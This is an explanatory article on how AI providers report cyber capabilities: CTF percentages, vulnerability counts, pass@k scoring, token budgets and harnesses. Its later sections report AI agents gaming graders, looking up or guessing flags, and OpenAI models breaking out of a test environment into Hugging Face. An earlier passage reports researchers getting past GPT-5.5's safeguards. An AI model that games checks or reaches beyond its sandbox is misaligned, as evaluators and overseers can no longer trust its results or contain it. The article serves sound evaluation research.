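# Comparing AI providers on cybersecurity: capture-the-flag scores, vulnerability counts and red-teaming reports

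## What AI providers publish about hacking ability

AI providers such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI publish measurements of how well their models can break into computer systems, mostly in the documents that accompany a new model. The same skill can help defenders find and repair weak points or help attackers exploit them. The providers publish four kinds of figures: capture-the-flag percentages, vulnerability totals, bounty and competition results, and red-teaming reports.

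A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is a hacking exercise in which the solver must obtain a secret string, the flag, from a target system. Providers report the share of these challenges that a model solves. Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations in April 2026. The model solved all 35 of the challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of 40, according to *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own test report.

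A vulnerability total counts the security flaws that a model has found in real software. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects.

Bounty and competition results come from contests set up by someone other than the provider. In a bug bounty, a software owner offers to pay outsiders for flaws they report. A hacking competition ranks entrants on the same targets. Results are given as a sum of money, a number of accepted reports or a place in a ranking. Competition tasks are also used to produce CTF percentages. Cybench, for example, took its tasks from four competitions. A model's score on those tasks is not a competition result, because the model solves them later and without opponents.

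Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it or trying to misuse it. The Decoder reported that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, took six hours to develop a method that got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on every malicious cyber request in their test. This result measures the safeguards, unlike the other three kinds of figure, which measure the model's skill.

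### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner does not permit. An exploit is a working attack that uses such a flaw. In 2026 Mythos Preview found a vulnerability in wolfSSL, a cryptography library. Billions of devices use wolfSSL, according to the security news site Help Net Security. The flaw was in how the library checks certificates, the digital documents that websites use to prove their identity. The model then built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates and host a fake bank website. Anthropic wrote that the site "would look perfectly legitimate" to the user. A patch is now available.

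The wolfSSL flaw is listed as CVE-2026-5194 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a standard name. A CVE record doesn't prove that anyone has written an exploit. A flaw can also be real without having a record, because maintainers sometimes ship a fix without publishing a notice.

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. To attack a computer, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. The model generates a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model generates the next command. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that assessments should therefore cover the whole system of model, harness, tools and autonomy, and that testing models in isolation understates the risk.

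A provider publishes most of its own results in a system card, a report on its tests of a model that comes out when the model is released. The provider chooses which tests to include. OpenAI describes its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as a detailed report of the work done to understand the model and reduce its risks. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports five cyber capability tests of its own and outside testing by AISI.

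### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Vulnerability discovery means finding a security flaw, while exploit development means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains the difference with a buffer overflow, a fault that lets a program write past the end of the memory set aside for some data. A model has to read the code and notice the line that allows the fault in order to discover it, and then has to work out an input that corrupts memory precisely enough to crash the program or, worse, run the attacker's own code.

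A model can be strong at finding flaws but ordinary at exploiting them, or the reverse, because the tasks differ. Finding flaws largely requires recognizing them, and many searchers can divide the code among themselves. Wrong suspicions take some time to check, but a search can still find a real flaw if nine out of ten are wrong. An exploit requires a series of steps that each depend on the last, often against defences designed to interrupt them, and an attack that is nearly right usually achieves nothing.

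Training affects the gap between a model's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them. In an Anthropic test built on the open-source testing project OSS-Fuzz, a model must find flaws and then exploit them with little human guidance. SecurityWeek reported that Claude Opus 5 found flaws at a rate close to that of Mythos 5, the company's most capable system at the time, but was well behind it at exploiting them. Anthropic presents this as deliberate, since it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. The discovery results alone would make the two models look nearly equal.

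Mythos Preview shows a similar split, with stronger evidence of a leap in exploiting flaws than in finding them. It turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship managed two, as Bruce Schneier and David Lie note in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* on Schneier on Security. Recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations rose far above their 2025 level after the model's release, but so did spending on the search, and Epoch AI could not separate the model's effect from that of the spending. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl is only one, unusually clean codebase, but the result suggests that earlier tools had already become good at finding flaws.

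Finding flaws and writing exploits are related skills. A working exploit shows that a suspected flaw is real, and Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at writing exploits. The distinction still matters when reading an announcement. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its flagship GPT-6 Astra trained for security work, found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws and produced working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. The Firefox number counts discoveries and the Linux number counts exploits, so the larger Linux number isn't evidence that the model is better at Linux than at Firefox.

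### Five conditions for comparing two figures

Two published figures can rank two models if they satisfy five conditions:

1. They measure the same ability.
2. They come from the same tasks or targets.
3. The evaluators used the same elicitation and budget.
4. The evaluators applied the same scoring rule.
5. Each figure belongs to a known model version with known safeguards.

Tests with similar names often measure different abilities. In CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 historical vulnerabilities, the model receives a description of each flaw and must produce an input that crashes the program, so the discovery is largely done before the model starts. OpenAI runs another benchmark, CVE-Bench, without giving the model a description of the flaw or the source code, so the model must find the flaw as well as exploit it. A lower score on CVE-Bench may reflect this harder task.

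Benchmarks that test the same ability can have different maximum attainable scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% for that model on ExploitBench, while GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised relative, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym. Both benchmarks test exploit development, but they include different kinds of flaws. ExploitBench consists of 41 flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, and experts know or strongly suspect that all of them let an attacker run arbitrary code. ExploitGym has 898 flaws from a wider range of software, including some that do not allow this; its creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% do. If the same maximum applied in OpenAI's run, 48.5% would be about three-quarters of the attainable score.

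Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes, through harness, prompts and budget, to bring out a model's full ability. AISI's cyber range Zero Energy, a simulated computer network in which an agent must complete a multi-step attack, shows how elicitation can affect results. GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median run as 42.6 hours for the older model and 15.4 hours for the newer. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have recorded at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures, and the two models' success rates would have appeared to differ widely. AISI says that a better harness, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results.

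The scoring rule determines what counts as a success and how many tries the model gets. AISI scores its CTF challenges on single attempts, whereas OpenAI has scored its own set by pass@12, the probability that at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. ExploitBench awards points for each of 16 steps towards full control, while ExploitGym gives one point for complete success and no partial credit. On CyberGym, leading models can crash the program more than 95% of the time, but the official rule counts only crashes that no longer occur after the developers have fixed the flaw in question.

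A model's name may refer to several checkpoints, which are versions saved at different points in its training. Some evaluators tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, and others tested the much stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April 2026. According to Epoch AI, confusion between the two versions explains part of the public argument over whether Mythos Preview was exceptional.

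Safeguards (refusal training, filters and account checks) can affect results even more than the checkpoint does. In OpenAI's testing, GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, while the general model GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A test of Sol on such requests would mostly measure its refusals. AISI ran Zero Energy with safeguards off and warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not describe the models as the public uses them.

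Two figures can meet all five conditions and still fail to distinguish the models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100% on Cybench, so their scores can't be used to measure how much stronger one is than the other.

### How one condition can reverse a ranking

Suppose two invented providers, Alder and Birch, test their models on the same 100 challenges, with the same scorer and all safeguards off. Each model gets one attempt per challenge. The only variable is the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write before the evaluator stops it.

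| Budget per attempt | Alder's model | Birch's model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 60% | 45% |
| 20 million tokens | 64% | 78% |

Alder's model either solves a challenge quickly or gets stuck, so it solves four more challenges with ten times the budget. Birch's model works slowly but keeps making progress. Alder leads by 15 points with the small budget, and Birch leads by 14 with the large one. Each provider can therefore truthfully announce that it has the better model if it reports only the budget at which it leads.

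The main risk is that readers will compare scores across the rows. If Alder publishes 60% and Birch publishes 78%, the 18-point difference reflects both the models' abilities and the size of their budgets, and readers can't tell how much each contributes without the rest of the table. Scores do level off in this way in real tests. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, stopped improving on AISI's ranges long before it reached its limit of 10 million tokens.

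### Who uses the figures

Governments use test results to judge what models can do and who should have them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports that US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for measuring the capabilities of leading models. It says policymakers and corporate security teams depend on such tests. A security team choosing a model has narrower needs. It needs to know how many real flaws the model will find in the team's own kind of software, how many false alarms staff must sort through, and whether the version the team can buy will answer its requests.

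Providers also use the figures to make decisions about their own models. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) cites a rise in CTF scores from 27% to 76% between two of its models, three months apart, as a reason to prepare for further gains. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level of its own risk scale. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations because it judged the model's hacking skill too dangerous for general release.

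Few of these users can wait for two figures that meet all five conditions, and they arguably don't need to. Epoch AI pooled about fifteen benchmarks into a single index, although the underlying tests differ in attempts, budgets and scoring. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Pooling is meant to partly cancel out the quirks of single tests. A large enough gap, such as 181 exploits against two, is also hard to explain by a difference in budget.

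Many decisions also don't require a ranking. After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, even though AISI had tested only OpenAI's models and the simulated network had no human defenders. That advice depended only on some models now being able to do what earlier ones could not.

This defence of rough comparison holds for large gaps and for questions about what models in general can do, but it is much weaker when someone has to choose between two leading models. Epoch AI's two intervals overlap, so the index is better evidence that both models were ahead of the trend than of the exact distance between them. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If each provider had produced its own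 number, with its own harness and budget, a buyer could have learned almost nothing from a gap of under three points.

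## How a capture-the-flag percentage is produced

To produce a CTF percentage, an evaluator picks challenges, gives a model the means to attack them, stops each attempt at some limit, counts the flags and averages the results. The choices made at each step change the result, sometimes by more than the difference between two generations of models. OpenAI's set of professional-level challenges is a convenient example because the system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, describes the procedure in some detail.

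### Choosing the challenges

OpenAI starts with public challenges that come with a working environment. They cover web applications, reverse engineering (analysing a program to work out how it functions), attacks on running programs, cryptography and a miscellaneous category. An in-house expert judges whether each challenge needs high-school, collegiate or professional skill. Solutions to collegiate and professional challenges must chain at least two exploitation steps and must not be copyable from a textbook. OpenAI used to report results for all three levels but now reports only the professional one.

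OpenAI also changed the set in July 2025, adding more recent challenges, rebalancing the types and removing tasks that were trivial or tested little. Removing easy tasks lowers a model's score even if the model stays the same. If a model solves 60 of 100 challenges and the evaluator drops 30 that it always solved, its score falls from 60% to 43%. Epoch AI therefore treats the original set, which OpenAI used for models up to o3, and the revised set, used from GPT-5 onward, as separate benchmarks.

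Evaluators also leave out some challenges because of infrastructure problems. For this reason, Anthropic ran 35 of Cybench's 40 challenges and OpenAI ran 34 of CVE-Bench's 40. A model that scores 100% on 35 challenges could score anywhere from 87.5% to 100% on all 40, and one that scores 80% on 34 could score from 68% to 83%. The error is small if the missing challenges are typical, but challenges that are hard to set up may be unusual in other ways too.

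The difficulty of the subset matters much more than its size. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym as a whole. For a test of whether models cheat, OpenAI (2026) picked some of the benchmark's hardest problems and planted a second, forbidden flag near each. On those problems, Astra captured the proper flag 1.3% of the time. The gap is smaller on CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on all 1,507 tasks in Anthropic's own run, while the benchmark's creators had published 22.0% for GPT-5 on 300 of them. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) warns that these two scores aren't directly comparable. Part of the gap is surely real progress, but the two percentages don't show how much.

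The mix of skills also affects the gap between models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that tests models for providers, gives separate averages for three groups of challenges. Astra beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol by 100% to 94% on network attacks, by 100% to 85% on vulnerability research and exploitation, and by only 52% to 51% on evading detection. If a test had four vulnerability research challenges for every evasion challenge, Astra would lead by about 12 points. With the proportions reversed, it would lead by about 4 points.

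### Hints, tools and internet access

The help a model gets on a challenge can vary. OpenAI runs CVE-Bench without a description of the flaw, but the benchmark also has a "one-day" configuration that supplies one. Cybench splits challenges into subtasks that can guide the model towards the flag, and its public leaderboard lists unguided scores separately. ExploitBench has runs with and without "nudging" of the model. Epoch AI took the better result of the two for each flaw, so its scores differ slightly from those on the benchmark's website.

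For its CTF runs, OpenAI gives the model a Linux machine with common hacking tools already installed. A human competitor would also have installed such tools long before the contest.

Whether to give agents internet access is harder to decide. Real attackers have it, and OpenAI reports that AISI allowed it in cyber-range tests so that agents could find their own tools. But solutions to public challenges are often published too, so an agent that can search the web may look up the answer, which is a form of contamination. Irregular intended to run its CTF-style tests without internet access, but OpenAI's models reached the internet anyway. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, DeepRed, that let agents search the web but filtered direct references to the flag and known write-ups of the challenge out of the results. The researchers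 checked runs by hand and found that the filter had worked.

### The harness

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long hacking session overflows it. Compaction condenses the earlier part of the session so that the model can continue in a fresh window. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.2-Codex's record on its professional challenges partly to compaction, because the model could keep making progress "instead of collapsing when the window fills". An evaluator whose harness lacked compaction would have measured a lower score for the same model.

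Tools inside the harness have a similar effect. Al-Kaswan and colleagues cite earlier work on EnIGMA, an agent whose interactive tools, such as debuggers, substantially improved performance on several security benchmarks. In their own study they ran every model in the same harness, but they accept that some models might do better in another and leave open whether the ranking would change. Using one harness removes the unfairness of comparing models run in different ones, but may introduce a smaller unfairness if it suits some models better than others.

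Providers also set the model's reasoning effort differently. According to *Section 3*, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on cyber tasks at default effort with extended thinking turned off, though the model had a "think" tool for reasoning between steps. OpenAI used the highest publicly available reasoning level for the evaluations in its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Comparing the two companies' figures may therefore mean comparing one model at default effort with another at its highest public level.

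Launch tables routinely mix results from different harnesses. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) shows Mythos Preview ahead of the best publicly reported competitor on 17 of 18 rows, including CyberGym. Anthropic ran its model on its own harness and took the other numbers from each vendor's publications, and nobody had independently verified those numbers. Government evaluators have been more cautious. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that their joint test of OpenAI's o1 "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities".

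Scores from a single provider may not be comparable, even on the same benchmark. In June 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber a score of 39.5% on ExploitGym, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. In August, OpenAI reported that the newer GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym when it ran both on a "new internal implementation" with stricter isolation. In November, OpenAI put GPT-5.6-Cyber at 32.1%, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Comparing the June and November percentages would therefore rank the older model higher, although the newer one did better in the direct comparison. The new implementation is the most likely explanation, but OpenAI may also have changed something between August and November.

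### The token budget

An evaluator has to limit each attempt by tokens, turns in the harness's loop, time or money. These limits used to matter little, because most models got stuck early and a larger budget only added expense.

An experiment in UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* suggests this has changed. AISI and Irregular each used a subset of their own private cyber tasks to compare models released before November 2025 with models released during that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or something close to it so that models could use the larger budgets. They found that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical evaluations allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also gained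 from larger budgets, but less.

In UK AISI's runs, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about five points.

Because of this pattern, a ranking can reverse when the token budget changes, as it did for the invented providers Alder and Birch. If one model scores 40% at 2 million tokens and gains 2 percentage points with each doubling, while another scores 30% and gains 5, the second will overtake the first at around 20 million tokens.

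AISI notes that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate any success rate precisely. It couldn't separate the harness's contribution from the model's, though models in the same type of harness differed in how well they used a larger budget. It also cites results from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which suggest that the pattern may not hold for all software engineering tasks.

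OpenAI has published a partial example of the same effect between two named models. ExploitBench's standard setting stops an agent after 300 turns, and in OpenAI's runs at that limit, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber, the version trained for security work. With 600 turns the gap narrowed, but Sol still led. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason longer and use more tokens, while Sol solved the tasks more efficiently.

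Cost is not the main obstacle to giving a single attempt a larger budget. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, and Irregular's most expensive challenges approached $100 per run. Evaluations become expensive when many tasks are each repeated many times. Irregular has proposed reporting the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high when the token cap is so low that almost every attempt fails, falls as the cap rises, and climbs again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. An evaluator can set the cap near the point where the cost per success is lowest.

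Tasks with a higher success rate can also cost more per success. In Irregular's tests of GPT-5.2-Codex, the model succeeded in 79% of attempts at network attacks and 49% of attempts at evasion, but each success cost $32.80 for network attacks and $17.90 for evasion.

### Counting attempts

Models don't behave identically each time, so a model may fail a challenge on Monday and solve it on Tuesday with nothing changed. Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, therefore rises with k. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1−p)^k, which gives:

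pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k

With p = 0.1, the model scores 10% at one attempt and 72% at twelve. No skill has been added between the two figures.

The evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. If the model succeeds in c of n runs, the standard estimator is:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures, so the estimator gives the probability that k of the recorded runs, picked at random, include at least one success. For one success in 16 runs and k = 12, there are 1,820 possible selections, and 455 of them miss the successful run. The estimate is therefore 75%, compared with a pass@1 of 6% for the same record.

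Putting the observed rate of 1 in 16 into the first formula gives only 54%, and scores calculated this way are too low on average. A task with a true success rate of 1 in 16 will often have no successes in 16 runs, and its score is then zero. The standard estimator balances those zeros by giving a higher value after a lucky run. Averaged over many repetitions of the experiment, it gives the correct 54%. A single lucky run can therefore add a lot to a score, and five successes in 16 already give 100%, since any twelve runs must then include a success.

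OpenAI runs each challenge in its CTF set 16 times, "recording the pass@12 metric over the best set of rollouts", where a rollout is one run. The system card doesn't define "best set". If OpenAI uses the standard estimator, one success in 16 counts as 75%. If it selects the twelve best runs, one success counts as 100%, and a task with a 10% chance of success per run scores 81% on average instead of 72%. Neither reading accounts for the whole phrase, because the standard estimator doesn't select a best set, and selecting the twelve best runs gives the same result as selecting the single best one. The phrase could also refer to the best of several batches of runs under different settings. The uncertainty matters little for comparisons among OpenAI's own models if the company applies the rule consistently, but an outsider can't reproduce the figure without knowing the rule.

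### Why the figures can't be converted

The formula can convert a pass@12 score into a pass@1 score for a single task, but not for an average over many tasks, because the average doesn't show how the successes are distributed among them.

If one model has a 30% chance of solving each of ten challenges, and a second always solves three and never solves the other seven, both score 30% at pass@1. At pass@12, the first model scores 98.6%, while the second still scores 30% because more attempts don't help with challenges it can't solve. A third model that always solves four challenges and never solves the other six would beat the first at pass@1, by 40% to 30%, but lose to it at pass@12, by 98.6% to 40%.

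These cases are the two extremes. For any set of tasks with a pass@1 average of 30%, the pass@12 average lies between 30% and 98.6%. Conversely, if OpenAI's 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 27% for GPT-5 are both pass@12 scores by the standard rule, the single-attempt average could be anywhere from 11% to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and from 3% to 27% for GPT-5. Because these ranges overlap, the rise from 27% to 76% doesn't strictly prove that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is more likely than GPT-5 to succeed on a given attempt, although it would take an odd distribution of successes for it not to be.

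Real results fall between the extremes. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering without source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, four attempts would have raised the score to 96%, so most of Sol's failures must have been on tasks it could rarely or never solve. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 88.0% to 99.2%, so most of its first-attempt failures were on tasks it could solve with more attempts. Readers couldn't draw either conclusion from the first-attempt scores alone, which is a good reason to publish both numbers.

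Whether pass@1 or pass@12 is more useful depends on who is attacking and the consequences of failure. A CTF solver knows an attempt has worked when they find the flag, so someone attacking a copy of a program on their own machine can try twelve times and keep the success. Pass@12 is more realistic for that person. An intruder in a monitored network may be caught after one clumsy failure. OpenAI gives a similar reason for using pass@1 on CVE-Bench, because consistency affects whether a model could avoid defences that look for repeated attempts. The company considers the flaws in that benchmark relatively straightforward, so a model that needs many tries to find them is not very reliable.

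More runs make a pass@1 score steadier but don't raise its expected value. *Cybench*, a page in the same set of notes as *Section 3*, records that Anthropic ran each challenge 30 times for Claude Opus 4.6 and 10 times for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's CVE-Bench score comes from three runs of each of 34 challenges, or 102 runs in all. In the worst case, chance could move such a score by about ten points in either direction, so a difference of a few points between two models may not reflect a difference in ability.

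### The rules in use

Scoring rules differ between providers and within them. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared companies' disclosures about how they drew out their models' abilities. One company's published results included pass@12 for CTFs, often pass@1 for self-improvement tests, and consensus@32 (the most common of 32 answers) for multiple-choice questions on biological risks. Several companies reported no tests or didn't mention their methods. The rules below come from Epoch AI's list of cyber benchmarks and the providers' own documents.

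| Test | Tasks | Attempts that count | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, run by Anthropic | 35 of 40 | pass@1, from 10 or 30 runs each | Average share of attempts that obtain the flag |
| OpenAI's professional CTFs | Original set up to o3, refactored set from GPT-5 | pass@12, from 16 runs each, "over the best set" | Average chance of a flag within twelve attempts |
| AISI's CTF suites | Four levels of difficulty | pass@1 | Average success rate at each level |
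| CVE-Bench, run by OpenAI | 34 of 40 | pass@1, from 3 runs each | Average share of attempts that exploit the application |
| OpenAI's cyber ranges | 11 scenarios for GPT-5.2-Codex, later 15 | pass@16 | Share of scenarios with at least one success in 16 |
| Anthropic's SCONE-Bench | 405 smart contracts | pass@8 | Share of contracts exploited; Anthropic's main measure is simulated money stolen |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws | pass@1 | Share of flaws fully exploited |
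| ExploitBench | 41 flaws | Average over all runs, or best of three | Steps reached out of 16, or highest level reached |
| XBOW's web exploit test | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Odds of success |

The same results can produce very different scores under these rules. If a model solves a task once in 16 runs, the standard estimator gives a score of 6% under pass@1, 50% under pass@8, 75% under pass@12 and 100% under pass@16. All four rules appear in the table.

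Under pass@16, OpenAI marks a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 runs. A model that succeeds in 4% of runs has a 48% chance of passing, so the result for a difficult scenario can be close to a coin toss. With 11 scenarios, each pass adds about nine percentage points to the score. GPT-5.2-Codex failed two scenarios that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed, which may be partly due to luck.

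The unit can also mislead. XBOW, a security company, reports odds, meaning the success rate divided by the failure rate. Odds of 9 and 3 look like a threefold difference but correspond to success rates of 90% and 75%. On SCONE-Bench, Anthropic's main measure is the simulated money a model steals from smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. A model that empties one contract holding a lot of money can therefore beat a model that breaks into many contracts holding little. Epoch AI avoided this by counting the contracts each model broke into.

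Anthropic's account of ExploitBench gives two figures from the same runs: the highest level of control that a model reached on each flaw in three trials, and the average number of steps out of 16 over all trials. One exceptional run can determine the first figure, so the average is a better measure of consistency. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's creators then checked the results and transcripts, so these figures are better evidence than a provider's unchecked ones.

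### Credit for part of a solution

All-or-nothing scoring hides the difference between a model that never finds a way in and one that gets within a step of the flag. Al-Kaswan and colleagues built DeepRed to measure that difference. Its ten challenges are complete virtual machines from HackMyVM, a public practice site, and the agent attacks them from a second machine on a private network. The researchers divided each challenge into checkpoints taken from a public write-up, such as identifying a service, recovering a password or gaining a first foothold. The score is the share of checkpoints a model completes.

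The researchers ran ten models three times on each challenge, with a limit of 60 steps per run. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max came first with 35%, MiniMax-M1 second with 22%, and Nemotron-3 Nano last with 5%. In the pilot runs, no agent had captured the final flag of any challenge, so an all-or-nothing rule would have given every agent 0%.

The 35% does not measure what the best models could do in 2026, because the researchers excluded models above a certain price and set a tight limit of 60 steps. GPT-5.1 Codex Max used 57 steps on average, so most of its runs probably ended at or near the limit. A higher limit might have raised its score, though perhaps not by much, because the researchers found that models made most of their progress in the first 20 steps. After that, agents tended to get lost, repeat failing commands or start again. Using more tokens didn't reliably help either. MiMo-V2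 Flash used 58 million tokens per challenge and scored 20%, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max used 32 million. This fits AISI's finding that the benefit of a large budget depends on the model.

A partial-credit score depends on where the checkpoints are placed, because each one counts equally. If a write-up describes the early search in four steps and the final takeover in one, a model that only searches well will collect most of the points. A different write-up of the same challenge could produce a different percentage from the same run. The researchers acknowledge that a write-up may skip steps or describe only one of several routes, although they saw no alternative routes in the runs they checked by hand.

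Someone also has to decide whether the model reached each checkpoint, which is less clear-cut than checking a flag. Four people graded 60 runs, two people to each run, and agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Grading a run by hand took up to several hours at first, so the researchers had one language model summarise the log and another judge the summary. The best pair reached a kappa of 0.72 with the human graders. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement was worse than chance with every judge they tried, so a poor choice of summariser would have made the percentages meaningless for the same agent runs.

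Partial and complete scores can't be converted into each other, and neither can pass@1 and pass@12. For its index, Epoch AI used the average number of steps that models completed on AISI's cyber ranges. For one range, AISI had published only that Mythos Preview succeeded completely in three out of ten attempts. That isn't enough to calculate the average number of steps, so Epoch AI had to leave the result out.

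## What a solved challenge may not show

An automatic scorer can confirm that a model submitted the right flag, but not how the model got it. The model may have looked the answer up or remembered it from training (contamination), or satisfied the scorer without doing the intended task (grader gaming). Some tasks are so easy or so badly specified that the result reveals little about hacking ability. In all these cases, the percentage of challenges solved can be calculated correctly and still be a misleading measure of skill.

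### Looked-up answers and fooled graders

CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its earlier tests for contamination and grader gaming and published the results in late 2025. It used a language model to screen the transcripts, and people checked every successful case the model flagged.

In logs covering all 40 Cybench tasks, CAISI found three instances in which GPT-5 solved a task with a solution from the internet, one in which o3 did, and none for the other models. Both were among the newer and more capable agents in the comparison, and GPT-5 was the newer of the two. Finding an answer online takes some skill, so looking up solutions may raise the scores of the strongest models most. Cutting off internet access doesn't entirely remove the problem, because agents also found a Cybench flag in a configuration file that should not have contained it.

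CVE-Bench tests whether a model's exploit works by checking only for a set effect on the target server, such as the creation of a particular file or a failure to respond. In CAISI's private version of the benchmark, which had 15 tasks, several models, including Claude Opus 4, o3 and GPT-4o, caused the effect without using the intended flaw. In one run, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a flaw that would make the server hang, but it overwhelmed the server with data instead. Several models passed the same few tasks in unintended ways, so the fault lay partly in the tasks. CVE-Bench's developers have since closed some of the loopholes.

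These counts don't show which model cheats most. CAISI reused logs collected for other purposes, so some models had more runs than others, and its search tool may have missed cases. The effect of cheating on a model's score also depends on the number of runs. If GPT-5 attempted each of the 40 Cybench tasks once, three looked-up solutions could raise its score by up to 7.5 points. With ten attempts per task, they would raise it by less than one point. Successful cheating was relatively rare on most of the benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, though no guess was right.

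A more drastic case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI models working on ExploitGym broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported that the models had expected to find ExploitGym solutions there. METR concluded in August that the models seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the scorer operated, rather than to steal the answers.

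### Where the flags came from

A model can also get a flag without cheating or attacking anything. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (August 2026), Milner, Shao and colleagues tried to trace every flag to its origin. They ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, with the same harness and a limit of $3 per attempt.

The 1,435 attempts produced 1,056 correct flags. From each log, the researchers reconstructed whether the model had attacked the target and where the flag first appeared. They called a flag "execution-backed" only if it came from the target after an attack.

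Of the 1,056 flags, 72.9% met that standard. For another 10.9%, the model worked out the flag in its reasoning and human reviewers accepted the derivation. The remaining 16.2% had no such support. Only 17 of these came from contamination, meaning the model's memory or an outside source, while 151 were exposed in the challenge environment, where the model could read them. The design of the challenges therefore inflated the scores far more than contamination did.

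The researchers describe two of the shortcuts. In a Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target, so it found the organisers' public write-up and took the flag from it. In a run on InterCode-CTF, another of the four benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it needed, called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag anyway. In both runs, a network failure had prevented the model from solving the challenge as intended, so some shortcuts may reflect the test set-up more than how the models usually behave.

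If only execution-backed flags count, every model's score falls by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. Although these falls are similar, the order of the models changes considerably. The rank correlation between the old and new scores is 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With six models, just a few changes in rank can lower the correlation that far.

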